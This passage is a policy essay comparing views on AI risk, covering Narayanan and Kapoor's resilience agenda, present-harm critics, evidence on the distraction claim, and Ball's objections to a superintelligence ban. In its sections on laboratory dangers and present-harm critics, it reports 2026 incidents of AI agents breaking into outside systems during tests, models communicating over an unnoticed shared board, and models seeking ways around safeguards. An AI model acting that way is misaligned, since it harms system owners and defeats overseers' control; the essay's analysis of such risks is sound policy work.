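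A professional code of conduct would add to Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, which mostly concerns products and institutions, because a doctor or an engineer can cite such a code when refusing an employer's order. The society has an interest in the idea, since it awards professional qualifications, and its signers chose themselves, as the other letters' signers did. The harder problem is that AI developers can't yet say what a model's goals are, whereas civil engineers know what keeps a bridge standing. A code can require honest testing, but nobody has yet invented a test that reveals a model's goals.

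### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, as an alternative to the statements. They favour measures that would help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI failures, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. They also want to protect the free press and equitable labour markets, which a democracy needs to withstand any kind of shock.

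The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, gives more detail. It proposes that friendly experts use AI to attack the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, so that weaknesses are found before real attackers exploit them. It also proposes extending bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, beyond technology companies' products. Against biological weapons, it recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make a dangerous compound with AI's help and report where the safeguards failed.

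Their model is the internet, where worms once caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers knocked major websites offline. Developers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and fixing flaws faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free for years, and defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems, gained more from them than attackers did. This is good evidence about cyberattacks, after which a hospital can restore its files from a backup, but weaker evidence about a pandemic, where defense depends on preventing the attack.

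It is also hard to tell whether a country has become more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt afterwards. Such indicators would make it possible to see when a policy of investing in resilience has failed.

### Why they oppose limits on the spread of models

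"AI as Normal Technology" gives several reasons against nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy. It covers any attempt to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning downloadable models.

Nuclear nonproliferation could work, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and its core techniques are public. They estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To preserve even that gap, governments would have to control downloadable models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single leak or a cheaper training method could undo these controls.

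They add that a market with few models is fragile, because attackers who find a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In such a market, only the staff of those few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

These are strong arguments against restricting access to an existing model. They are weaker against a halt, because a model that has not been trained cannot be leaked. Enforcement would still be a problem, since a halt would also have to stop developers in every country. Even a delay of a few months can be useful. The May essay accepts that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

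They acknowledge that their plan needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the American government as bad at all of this. Restrictions appeal to politicians partly because the president can impose them alone.

### Comparison with the Singapore Consensus

Both sides want more evidence for assessing risk, but they disagree about what kind to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety researchers spend too much effort testing dangerous capabilities and too little studying how criminals actually use AI. In one test of persuasion, an AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into sabotage. The Consensus also asks researchers to measure how likely a harm is, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make a well-founded estimate for extinction.

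Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the Consensus most about development, where the Consensus covers ways to build systems that behave as intended. They do not oppose alignment, and they support research into designs that are less prone to exploiting loopholes. But they don't believe that training can stop misuse. A criminal can ask a model for a persuasive email without mentioning that it will carry a link to a fake bank, so the request doesn't reveal the harmful plan. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the email. This argument is convincing for misuse, but it doesn't help much with a model that is pursuing the wrong goal, because then the model itself is the source of the harmful plan.

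The two agree almost completely on control. Narayanan and Kapoor also want monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and agents with no more access than a task requires, and they expect such supervision to become a large part of human work. They would leave more of this supervision to the organisations that use AI and less to developers.

The organisers of the Singapore Consensus moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2026, when they made societal resilience a fourth area. The two programmes still differ, because the Consensus leaves out policy and most of the measures in the May essay are policies.

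### Evidence from 2026

The best recent evidence for slow effects comes from programming, where workers adopted AI unusually quickly. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

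Narayanan's account of the job helps to explain the gap. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, and afterwards testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it. Suppose that AI makes the coding third 2.8 times as fast, which is one way to read a 180% increase, and changes nothing else. A project that used to take one month then takes

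2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 ≈ 0.79 months,

so the same people can finish about 27% more projects. Even instant coding would allow only 50% more. The closeness of 27% to the measured 30% is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and more code is not the same as faster code. Still, the result supports the claim that effects lag behind capability. The lag here came from the rest of the job, since the programmers had already adopted the tools. It would shrink quickly if AI learned to do the other two-thirds.

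A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Four years after ChatGPT appeared, this level of adoption is consistent with AI spreading over decades, but also with a much faster spread that has only just begun. The figures also don't measure how much those firms use AI.

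Capabilities have risen very fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. This does not contradict the claim about slow adoption, because Narayanan and Kapoor always expected test scores to run ahead of practical use. After the disappointing release of GPT-5 brought them new readers, they told those readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they might have misunderstood the thesis. They can fairly say the same to people who turn against the thesis because of an impressive release.

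In July Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the sudden connections between distant ideas that mark great human discoveries. On 2 December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a five-page proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Narayanan had allowed for exceptions in narrow fields, and he expects AI to do best where people can check the answer, as in mathematics. But the proof weakens his case that AI lacks creativity, and with it the claim that AI alone will not far outdo people.

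AI's part in AI research matters most, because Narayanan defends the whole framework only "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But when Kapoor and his team asked frontier agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Both results can be true, since a four-hour task is much easier to specify and check than a good research question. They suggest that nobody should assume the discontinuity is decades away.

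Narayanan adds that AI self-improvement would not transform the economy by itself, since a new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can take 10–15 years. Like Pinker's point about experiments, this is a better reason to doubt that AI will produce cures quickly than to doubt that it will cause harm quickly.

### Dangers inside the laboratory

Slow adoption protects against AI systems that can cause harm only once hospitals, banks and ministries adopt them, but not against systems that cause harm before anyone has adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in their May essay, noting that an attacker doesn't have to go through organisations' slow adoption process. Neither did the AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Zvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what was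 in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-ins also count against the claim that organisations test systems before trusting them, because the harm happened during the tests.

An AI company that automates its research by using its own models to build the next ones is inventor, manufacturer and customer at once, so it can skip most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about this.

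Defences outside the model would still help. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, wherever they came from. But defenders can't easily prepare for abilities that nobody outside the laboratory has seen, so the transparency rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support are more urgent than their timetable suggests.

### Replies from the AI 2027 authors

Scott Alexander answered the original essay in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of his arguments was that individuals adopt AI much faster than institutions do. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient today, even if the hospital hasn't approved it. This is a good objection to the essay's claim about adoption, but a doctor who asks for advice still makes the decision. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later reply that covers much of the same ground, suggests that the essay is popular because people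 would like it to be true. People probably would like it to be true, but this isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

Later in 2025 the two sides wrote a joint article for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop doing so once such a system came into use. They also both supported transparency and building governments' ability to follow what AI companies are doing. Much of the dispute is therefore about when such a system will arrive and whether governments should act before they know.

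The *AI 2027* group now wants much more than preparation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to seek a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that rivals can catch up within months, but they see this as a reason to strengthen defences before everyone has the technology.

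One possible compromise appears in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which recommends that the American government prepare to control the pace of automated AI research without yet deciding to do so. Any intervention would apply only to development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This comes close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, because preparing to intervene doesn't restrict anyone until the government acts. They might reply that governments seldom leave a new power unused. Their own example is the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer, though courts and later administrations eventually undid those controls.

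## The argument that the statements distract from present harms

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry about the powers that governments might take to prevent a catastrophe, present-harm critics worry about the damage that governments and companies overlook while discussing one. Four of these critics had a particular reason to answer the March 2023 pause letter, because its first footnote cited their 2021 paper, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". The four were the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had led research on AI ethics at Google. "Stochastic parrots" is a nickname for language models, which the four critics say string words together by probability without understanding them.

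### The reply to the pause letter

They replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The four agreed with several of the letter's proposals, some of which they had made first. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as supporting watermarks and records of origin, which help people tell real media from synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

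They used "hype" to mean phrases such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". In a post that ForkLog reproduces, Gebru complained that the signers had cited the paper while saying nearly the opposite. According to Gebru, a main point of the paper is that claims of human-competitive intelligence are one of the biggest harms of language models. People who imagine a mind behind a chatbot will trust its answers too readily and blame the machine for its mistakes instead of the company that sold it.

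That is a plausible account of how exaggeration does damage, but a description is hype only if it is false. "Human-competitive" was debatable in March 2023. It is much harder to call it an exaggeration now that models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, although a model's skill at mathematics is no reason to trust its medical advice.

The four also objected to longtermism, which they associated with the letter's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute. Longtermism is the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the wellbeing of the enormous number of people who may live in the far future. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms they considered more pressing: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media that spread prejudice and make information less reliable, and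 the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

They were closer to the pessimists than to the companies in denying that the race towards larger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They attributed the race to decisions made for profit.

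### *The AI Con* and the warnings of 2026

Bender developed the argument with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR. Their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, contrasted wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Their book *The AI Con* followed in May 2025. According to the netwars review *The AI Con* (2025), the book argues that "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to save everyone, share a belief in a machine of almost unlimited power and overlook what existing software does to people.

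Bender and Hanna, quoted in the design magazine Eye, say that people who care about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions. Instead, they see a "mad dash" towards models that use ever more energy. This is a fair complaint about company heads who signed the extinction statement and kept building such models, but it doesn't apply to the signers of the pause letter, who asked for that dash to stop.

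A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that the book's picture of AI was accurate for 2020 but is now out of date, and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. This criticism is serious for their claim that extinction is a fantasy, because that claim depends on what AI can do. It matters less for their claims about present harms, since a faulty face match can lead to a wrongful arrest however capable other AI systems are.

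Gebru applied the same reasoning to the warnings of autumn 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. In an earlier interview with WIRED, she had dismissed the idea that models had "gone rogue". Moskovitz (2026) quotes her asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, and that builders need permits.

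The comparison works well for deciding who should pay. It also supports something like the October letter, whose signers wanted international standards for containing models. It works less well for preventing the next failure, because models, unlike bridges, can look for ways around their safeguards. Whoever investigates the break-ins of 2026 has to find out why the models kept going, as well as whose lapses made the break-ins possible.

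Bender has become much more radical since the 2023 reply, which mostly asked for better rules. In August, Bender (2026) recommended moving from an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" to firm resistance to "AI".

### Whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms

Present-harm critics often make two claims together. One is that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from present harms, and the other is that it gives authority to the people who build the systems. Either could be true without the other. The distraction claim needs these premises:

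Premise 1: Public concern, legislative time and research money are limited.

Premise 2: Talk of extinction uses up some of them.

Premise 3: Without such talk, much of that share would go to the harms AI already does.

Conclusion: Statements about extinction leave present harms with less.

Premise 3 is the weak one, because a senator who stopped thinking about superintelligence might turn to farm subsidies rather than to AI's present harms. Still, replying that society can worry about both is too easy, because the signers of the extinction statement asked for a "global priority", and priorities compete for attention. Some signers have openly ranked the dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Hinton as calling takeover by a smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and Max Tegmark as saying that after extinction "all these other issues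 cease to even matter".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce public concern about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

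Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the catastrophe headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12, not significant |
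| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

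The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about other harms. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second study favours the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

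This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people less concerned about bias and job losses. But participants saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is little compared with years of news. They also rated each danger on its own scale from 1 to 10, so they could give high marks to both. Parliaments have limited time, so attention to one danger can leave less for another. For that reason *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present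 problems.

Extinction also seems to attract relatively little public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They want to mobilise the public for stronger regulation of AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down an effective message. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage from around the world, in which existential risk came fifth out of six kinds of risk. Environmental risk, which Bender and Hanna emphasise, came last.

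### Legislative time and research money

Evidence about legislatures is patchier. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of all 18 American state committees on AI that had published one. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in only 16%, and AI pursuing its own goals in none. Since the reports don't discuss extinction, it can hardly have displaced other topics in them.

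The committees neglected some subjects that matter to critics concerned with present harms. Only 16% of the reports mentioned the concentration of power, and only 5% mentioned the loss of human agency. Enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause than the safety statements, since the committees discussed AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks and mentioned no risks in agriculture.

Other governments have spent time on catastrophic risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of a leading argument for existential risk, cites the British summit of 2023 and a California bill, SB 1047, aimed largely at such risks. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Governor Newsom vetoed that bill and signed others on deepfakes. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias,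 fraud and lost jobs, and conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, and their examples end in 2024. Silva and Oduro cite 2025 announcements by the governors of California and New York as signs of a shift towards catastrophic risk.

None of these examples shows whether a bill on discrimination failed because legislators were focused on extinction risk. Finding out would require comparing hearing time, or the outcomes of similar bills, before and after 2023, and there seems to be no study that does this.

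The best figures on research come from Silva and Oduro, who used language models to help sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. The ethics share stayed at roughly 5–7%, while the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Safety research therefore doesn't appear to have displaced ethics research, though the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the general AI and language conferences, and ethics research might have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable.

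Little of the safety research was about catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping models under control. Most of the others covered how models work internally, how to find weaknesses by attacking them, or how to train them to behave better.

Silva and Oduro's main complaint is that safety research ignores people. About 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics. But the omission has consequences. Several papers found that methods for making models less toxic, and some alignment training, work badly for speakers of African American English. The papers described this as an ethics problem,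 although the safety measures had caused it.

The evidence is weakest on funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that AI ethics organisations were still getting grants. Neither fact shows what donors would otherwise have done. Finding out would take a study of the same funders over many years, and nobody appears to have published one.

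### Whether it gives power to the people who build AI

The claim about power can survive even if the distraction claim is false. It runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: People who think the main danger is a future superintelligence will turn for advice to those who know most about building one.

Premise 2: Most of those experts work for AI companies or depend on their money.

Premise 3: Whoever defines a danger has a large say in what counts as a remedy.

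Conclusion: Talk of extinction strengthens the companies' hold on the rules and sidelines the people their products harm.

The argument does not depend on the companies intending any of this. Its third premise has some support in the companies' own safety frameworks, which state what capabilities would oblige a developer to add safeguards. Because each company writes its own framework, it can leave out harms that its customers are already complaining about. Silva and Oduro note that most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

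Premise 1 is more doubtful, because companies seem to get this influence whether or not anyone mentions extinction. New Jersey's committee on AI heard from 35 outside participants, 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Yet its report, like the other 17, did not discuss AI pursuing its own goals. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about tobacco and energy companies, which dominated policy debates while playing down the dangers of their products.

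The claim is strongest against the extinction statement, which let the heads of three leading companies benefit from the prestige of independent scientists. It is weak against the letter of October 2026, which academics drafted and whose proposal would put the companies under an international body. Comparing who testifies at hearings on catastrophic risk with who testifies at hearings on discrimination would be a fairer test of the claim than looking at any single statement.

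### What present-harm critics want instead

These critics put transparency first. According to netwars, Bender and Hanna urge people to ask how a system was evaluated, who benefits from it and whom it harms, and where its data and labour came from. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research neglects basic practices such as proper documentation and not testing a model on its own training data. Testing on training data makes a model look better than it is. Good documentation might have warned hospitals about the flaw in Epic's sepsis tool. Gebru also wants research money that doesn't come from corporations or the military, so that researchers choose their work out of scientific curiosity and concern for people's wellbeing.

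The second demand of present-harm critics is that the law treat an AI system as a product for which its makers and users are liable. A great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to forecast superintelligence first. Liability is less useful against the largest dangers. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, so a firm worth $10 billion stands to lose the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

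The critics also want protection for workers, including those who label data and filter out vile text for AI companies and those whose employers use AI against them. Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* says the book discusses the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, which protested film studios' plans for AI. The consensus statements address worker protection the least of the critics' demands. The signers of the pause letter did call for watermarks and liability.

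In Washington, the most direct threat to these demands has come from people who want fewer rules of any kind. In May 2025, Hanna told Tech Policy Press in *Taking on the AI Con* that trying to educate policymakers had been "really awful". The House of Representatives had just passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Congress eventually rejected the moratorium, which could have blocked state laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

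### A measure that serves both aims

A public registry of AI incidents, which the signers of the October letter want for containment failures, would be useful to both groups. Each entry could name the developer and the organisation using the system, and record what went wrong, whom it harmed, which safeguards failed and how long it took anyone to notice. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit this form, as would the American health algorithm, cited by Silva and Oduro, that referred too few Black patients for care. A security researcher could check whether models evade restrictions more often as they become more capable, and a lawyer could check whether a company knew about a fault before it sold the product.

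The registry would have to cover more than the letter proposes, because discrimination rarely happens as a single event. A hypothetical algorithm might refer 30 out of every 100 sick white patients and 20 out of every 100 equally sick Black patients. Ten more Black patients would get a referral if the algorithm referred them at the same rate as white patients, but no patient can tell whether they are one of the ten. The disparity only shows up when someone compares the totals, so the registry must accept statistical audits as well as reports of accidents. It would also need a different publication schedule for discrimination, because keeping a security flaw secret until it is fixed protects people, but delaying a report of discrimination does nothing for the victims.

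The overlap may extend beyond this one measure. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing those harms also helps prevent catastrophe. The paper describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate how much they matter.

### A measure on which the aims compete

Disclosure of training data is harder to agree on. Bender wants companies to reveal what they trained their models on. In VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers*, she noted that OpenAI had called withholding this information "a matter of safety". If the data were public, outsiders could check it for prejudice, private information and work used without permission. Less careful developers could also use it to build a similar model sooner. Anyone who fears frontier development has reason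 to worry about that, even though secrecy also protects OpenAI from lawsuits.

A government could require companies to show their training data only to approved auditors. This would address most of the worry about rivals and expose some of the prejudice in the data, but the public would again have to trust a small circle of experts, which is what critics who make the claim about power object to. A searchable index would go a little further by letting a novelist find out whether a company had used her books, without letting her download everything else. She still couldn't tell what the model had learned about people like her from the rest of the data.

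## The objection that the demands are too vague to carry out

The dispute over training data is about details, such as who may see the data and on what terms. Consensus statements mostly omit such details because each one would drive away some signers. Drafters therefore benefit from not specifying who would enforce a demand, or how. Critics object that the resulting agreement is partly an illusion, because each signer can imagine a different policy.

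Margaret Mitchell raised a small version of this objection in 2023. The pause letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and she told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She was right, because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not compare its own plans with it. Test results would not have settled the question either, since a model might score higher than GPT-4 on programming and lower on law. But the pause was meant to be voluntary at first, and a laboratory that wanted to comply could have trained nothing larger than its existing models. This ambiguity would matter more in legislation, because companies would have a reason to exploit it.

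### Ball's argument

Dean Ball made the fullest case against the conditional prohibition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his original post. He expanded on it the following month in a debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball thinks researchers could not show that a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one and studying them in a restricted setting. A ban that ends when scientists agree on safety must therefore exempt somebody, in what he calls a "sanctioned venue and institution". For the ban to hold worldwide, governments would have to run that institution. Governments, which already have armies and police, would then also control the only laboratory that could lawfully build the most powerful technology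 in history. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". According to Zvi, he added that any version of the policy with the details filled in "would not feel nice to sign".

He is probably right about the signatures. Tegmark agreed in the debate that people had signed for very different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, feared that workers would end up living on handouts, and religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A guarded government laboratory might satisfy Mullen, but it would not address the others' concerns. Nobody seems to have asked the signatories what they would accept, though this would now be easy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out one detailed prohibition in *An International Agreement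 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the institute could send it to everyone on its list.

The rest of Ball's argument is weaker. If nobody can establish safety without building a superintelligence, then a private company can't either, and the first one to try will be experimenting on everyone else. Ball's first step therefore gives as much reason to fear the present race as to fear a ban.

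It is also doubtful that a ban would require a world authority. Simeon, replying to Ball online, pointed out that countries regularly ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain first ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states that do the same. According to Zvi, Ball himself wrote when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 that a mechanism for slowing AI down could start with only the United States and China. A slowdown is easier to agree on than a ban, but if two governments could enforce a slowdown through their own laws, they might also be able to enforce a ban.

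Scott Alexander also asked why Ball's imagined institution would be worse than doing nothing. The answer depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control, without regulation, at over 90%. Suppose a world authority would prevent any AI takeover but had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of becoming a permanent tyranny, which would be just as bad. Creating it would make disaster 200 times more likely on Ball's estimate, but would cut the chance from over 90% to 2% on Tegmark's. Because their estimates are so far apart, a better-drafted statement would not have settled their disagreement.

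### Stating an aim before a plan

Alexander also defended vague statements in general, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out specific plans. His example was apparently the abolition of slavery, since Ball replied that this analogy made some sense.

Tegmark's example was child labour, which campaigners rightly said should end even though nobody had yet settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". In the debate he said he expected broad public agreement to create political will, after which experts would draft the law. "The vagueness was not a bug, but a feature", he said. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Zvi doubted that this was relevant, but it is, because a factory inspector in 1900 could recognise a child, and a legislature that set the minimum age a year too low could raise it later. Nobody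 has seen a superintelligence, and if Tegmark is right about the danger, a limit set slightly wrong might be impossible to correct.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended the statement as "basically common sense" and obviously not a detailed policy proposal. Many people must have read it that way. But Ball objects that the text calls for a "prohibition", which is a policy. If the drafters had written that the signers oppose a race to superintelligence, they would have expressed the common-sense view without prompting Ball to ask who would enforce a prohibition.

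Stating the aim first also leaves the plan to whoever works out the details later. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández expects that if people in AI safety don't define what they want to ban, policymakers will choose whatever is easiest to measure, and company lawyers will then find ways around it.

### The common knowledge defence

Zvi's main defence is that the statement makes opposition to superintelligence common knowledge, which it can do without a plan. The institute gave this as the statement's purpose, as the Center for AI Safety had done for the extinction statement.

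Suppose two companies are racing and the head of each would privately prefer to stop. Stopping together is worth 10 points to each of them. Carrying on is worth 0. Stopping alone costs 20, because the rival takes the market. If one head thinks the other will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worthwhile only if

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be more than two-thirds. At first each sees an even chance that the other wants to stop, so both carry on.

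If a friend privately tells the first head that the second also wants to stop, nothing changes, because the first can work out that the second has heard nothing, still sees an even chance and will carry on. If the friend then tells the second head separately, each knows that the other wants to stop, but neither knows that the other has been told. Each can count on the other only if the friend tells them both in the same room. A public list of names has the same effect as telling everyone together.

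The example supports the defence in principle, but it doesn't fit the 2025 statement well. No head of an American frontier company signed that statement, so it could not reassure any of them about the others. Three of them signed the extinction statement, which doesn't mention stopping. The two heads in the example also agree on what "stop" means. If one thinks it means no larger training runs and the other thinks it means no new products, each will soon accuse the other of cheating. A vague text can make a worry common knowledge, but to act together, people also need common knowledge of what they are going to do.

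The defence works better for the public and for politicians, since a senator of either party can find allies on a list that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Companies notice public opinion too. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), because otherwise people would get angry and not let the company build it.

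### Recognising a superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute defines a superintelligence as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This excludes programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they do one kind of task. Ball told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that such programs are already narrow superintelligences. Tegmark names AlphaFold as the sort of tool he wants more of.

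The strongest systems of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, don't meet the definition either. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's short research tasks. One broad failure like this is enough for a regulator to rule out "essentially all".

The next few generations of AI will be harder to classify. In the debate, Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, was better than anyone at law and programming, and was speeding up AI research. He expected it by roughly 2030, thought it need not be dangerous, and feared that a statute would ban it. AI models have since settled several famous mathematical problems, though not most of mathematics. The system Ball described would still be legal under the institute's wording if people remained better at tasks such as running a company or calming a frightened patient. It might well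 be illegal under the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks" in the institute's press release.

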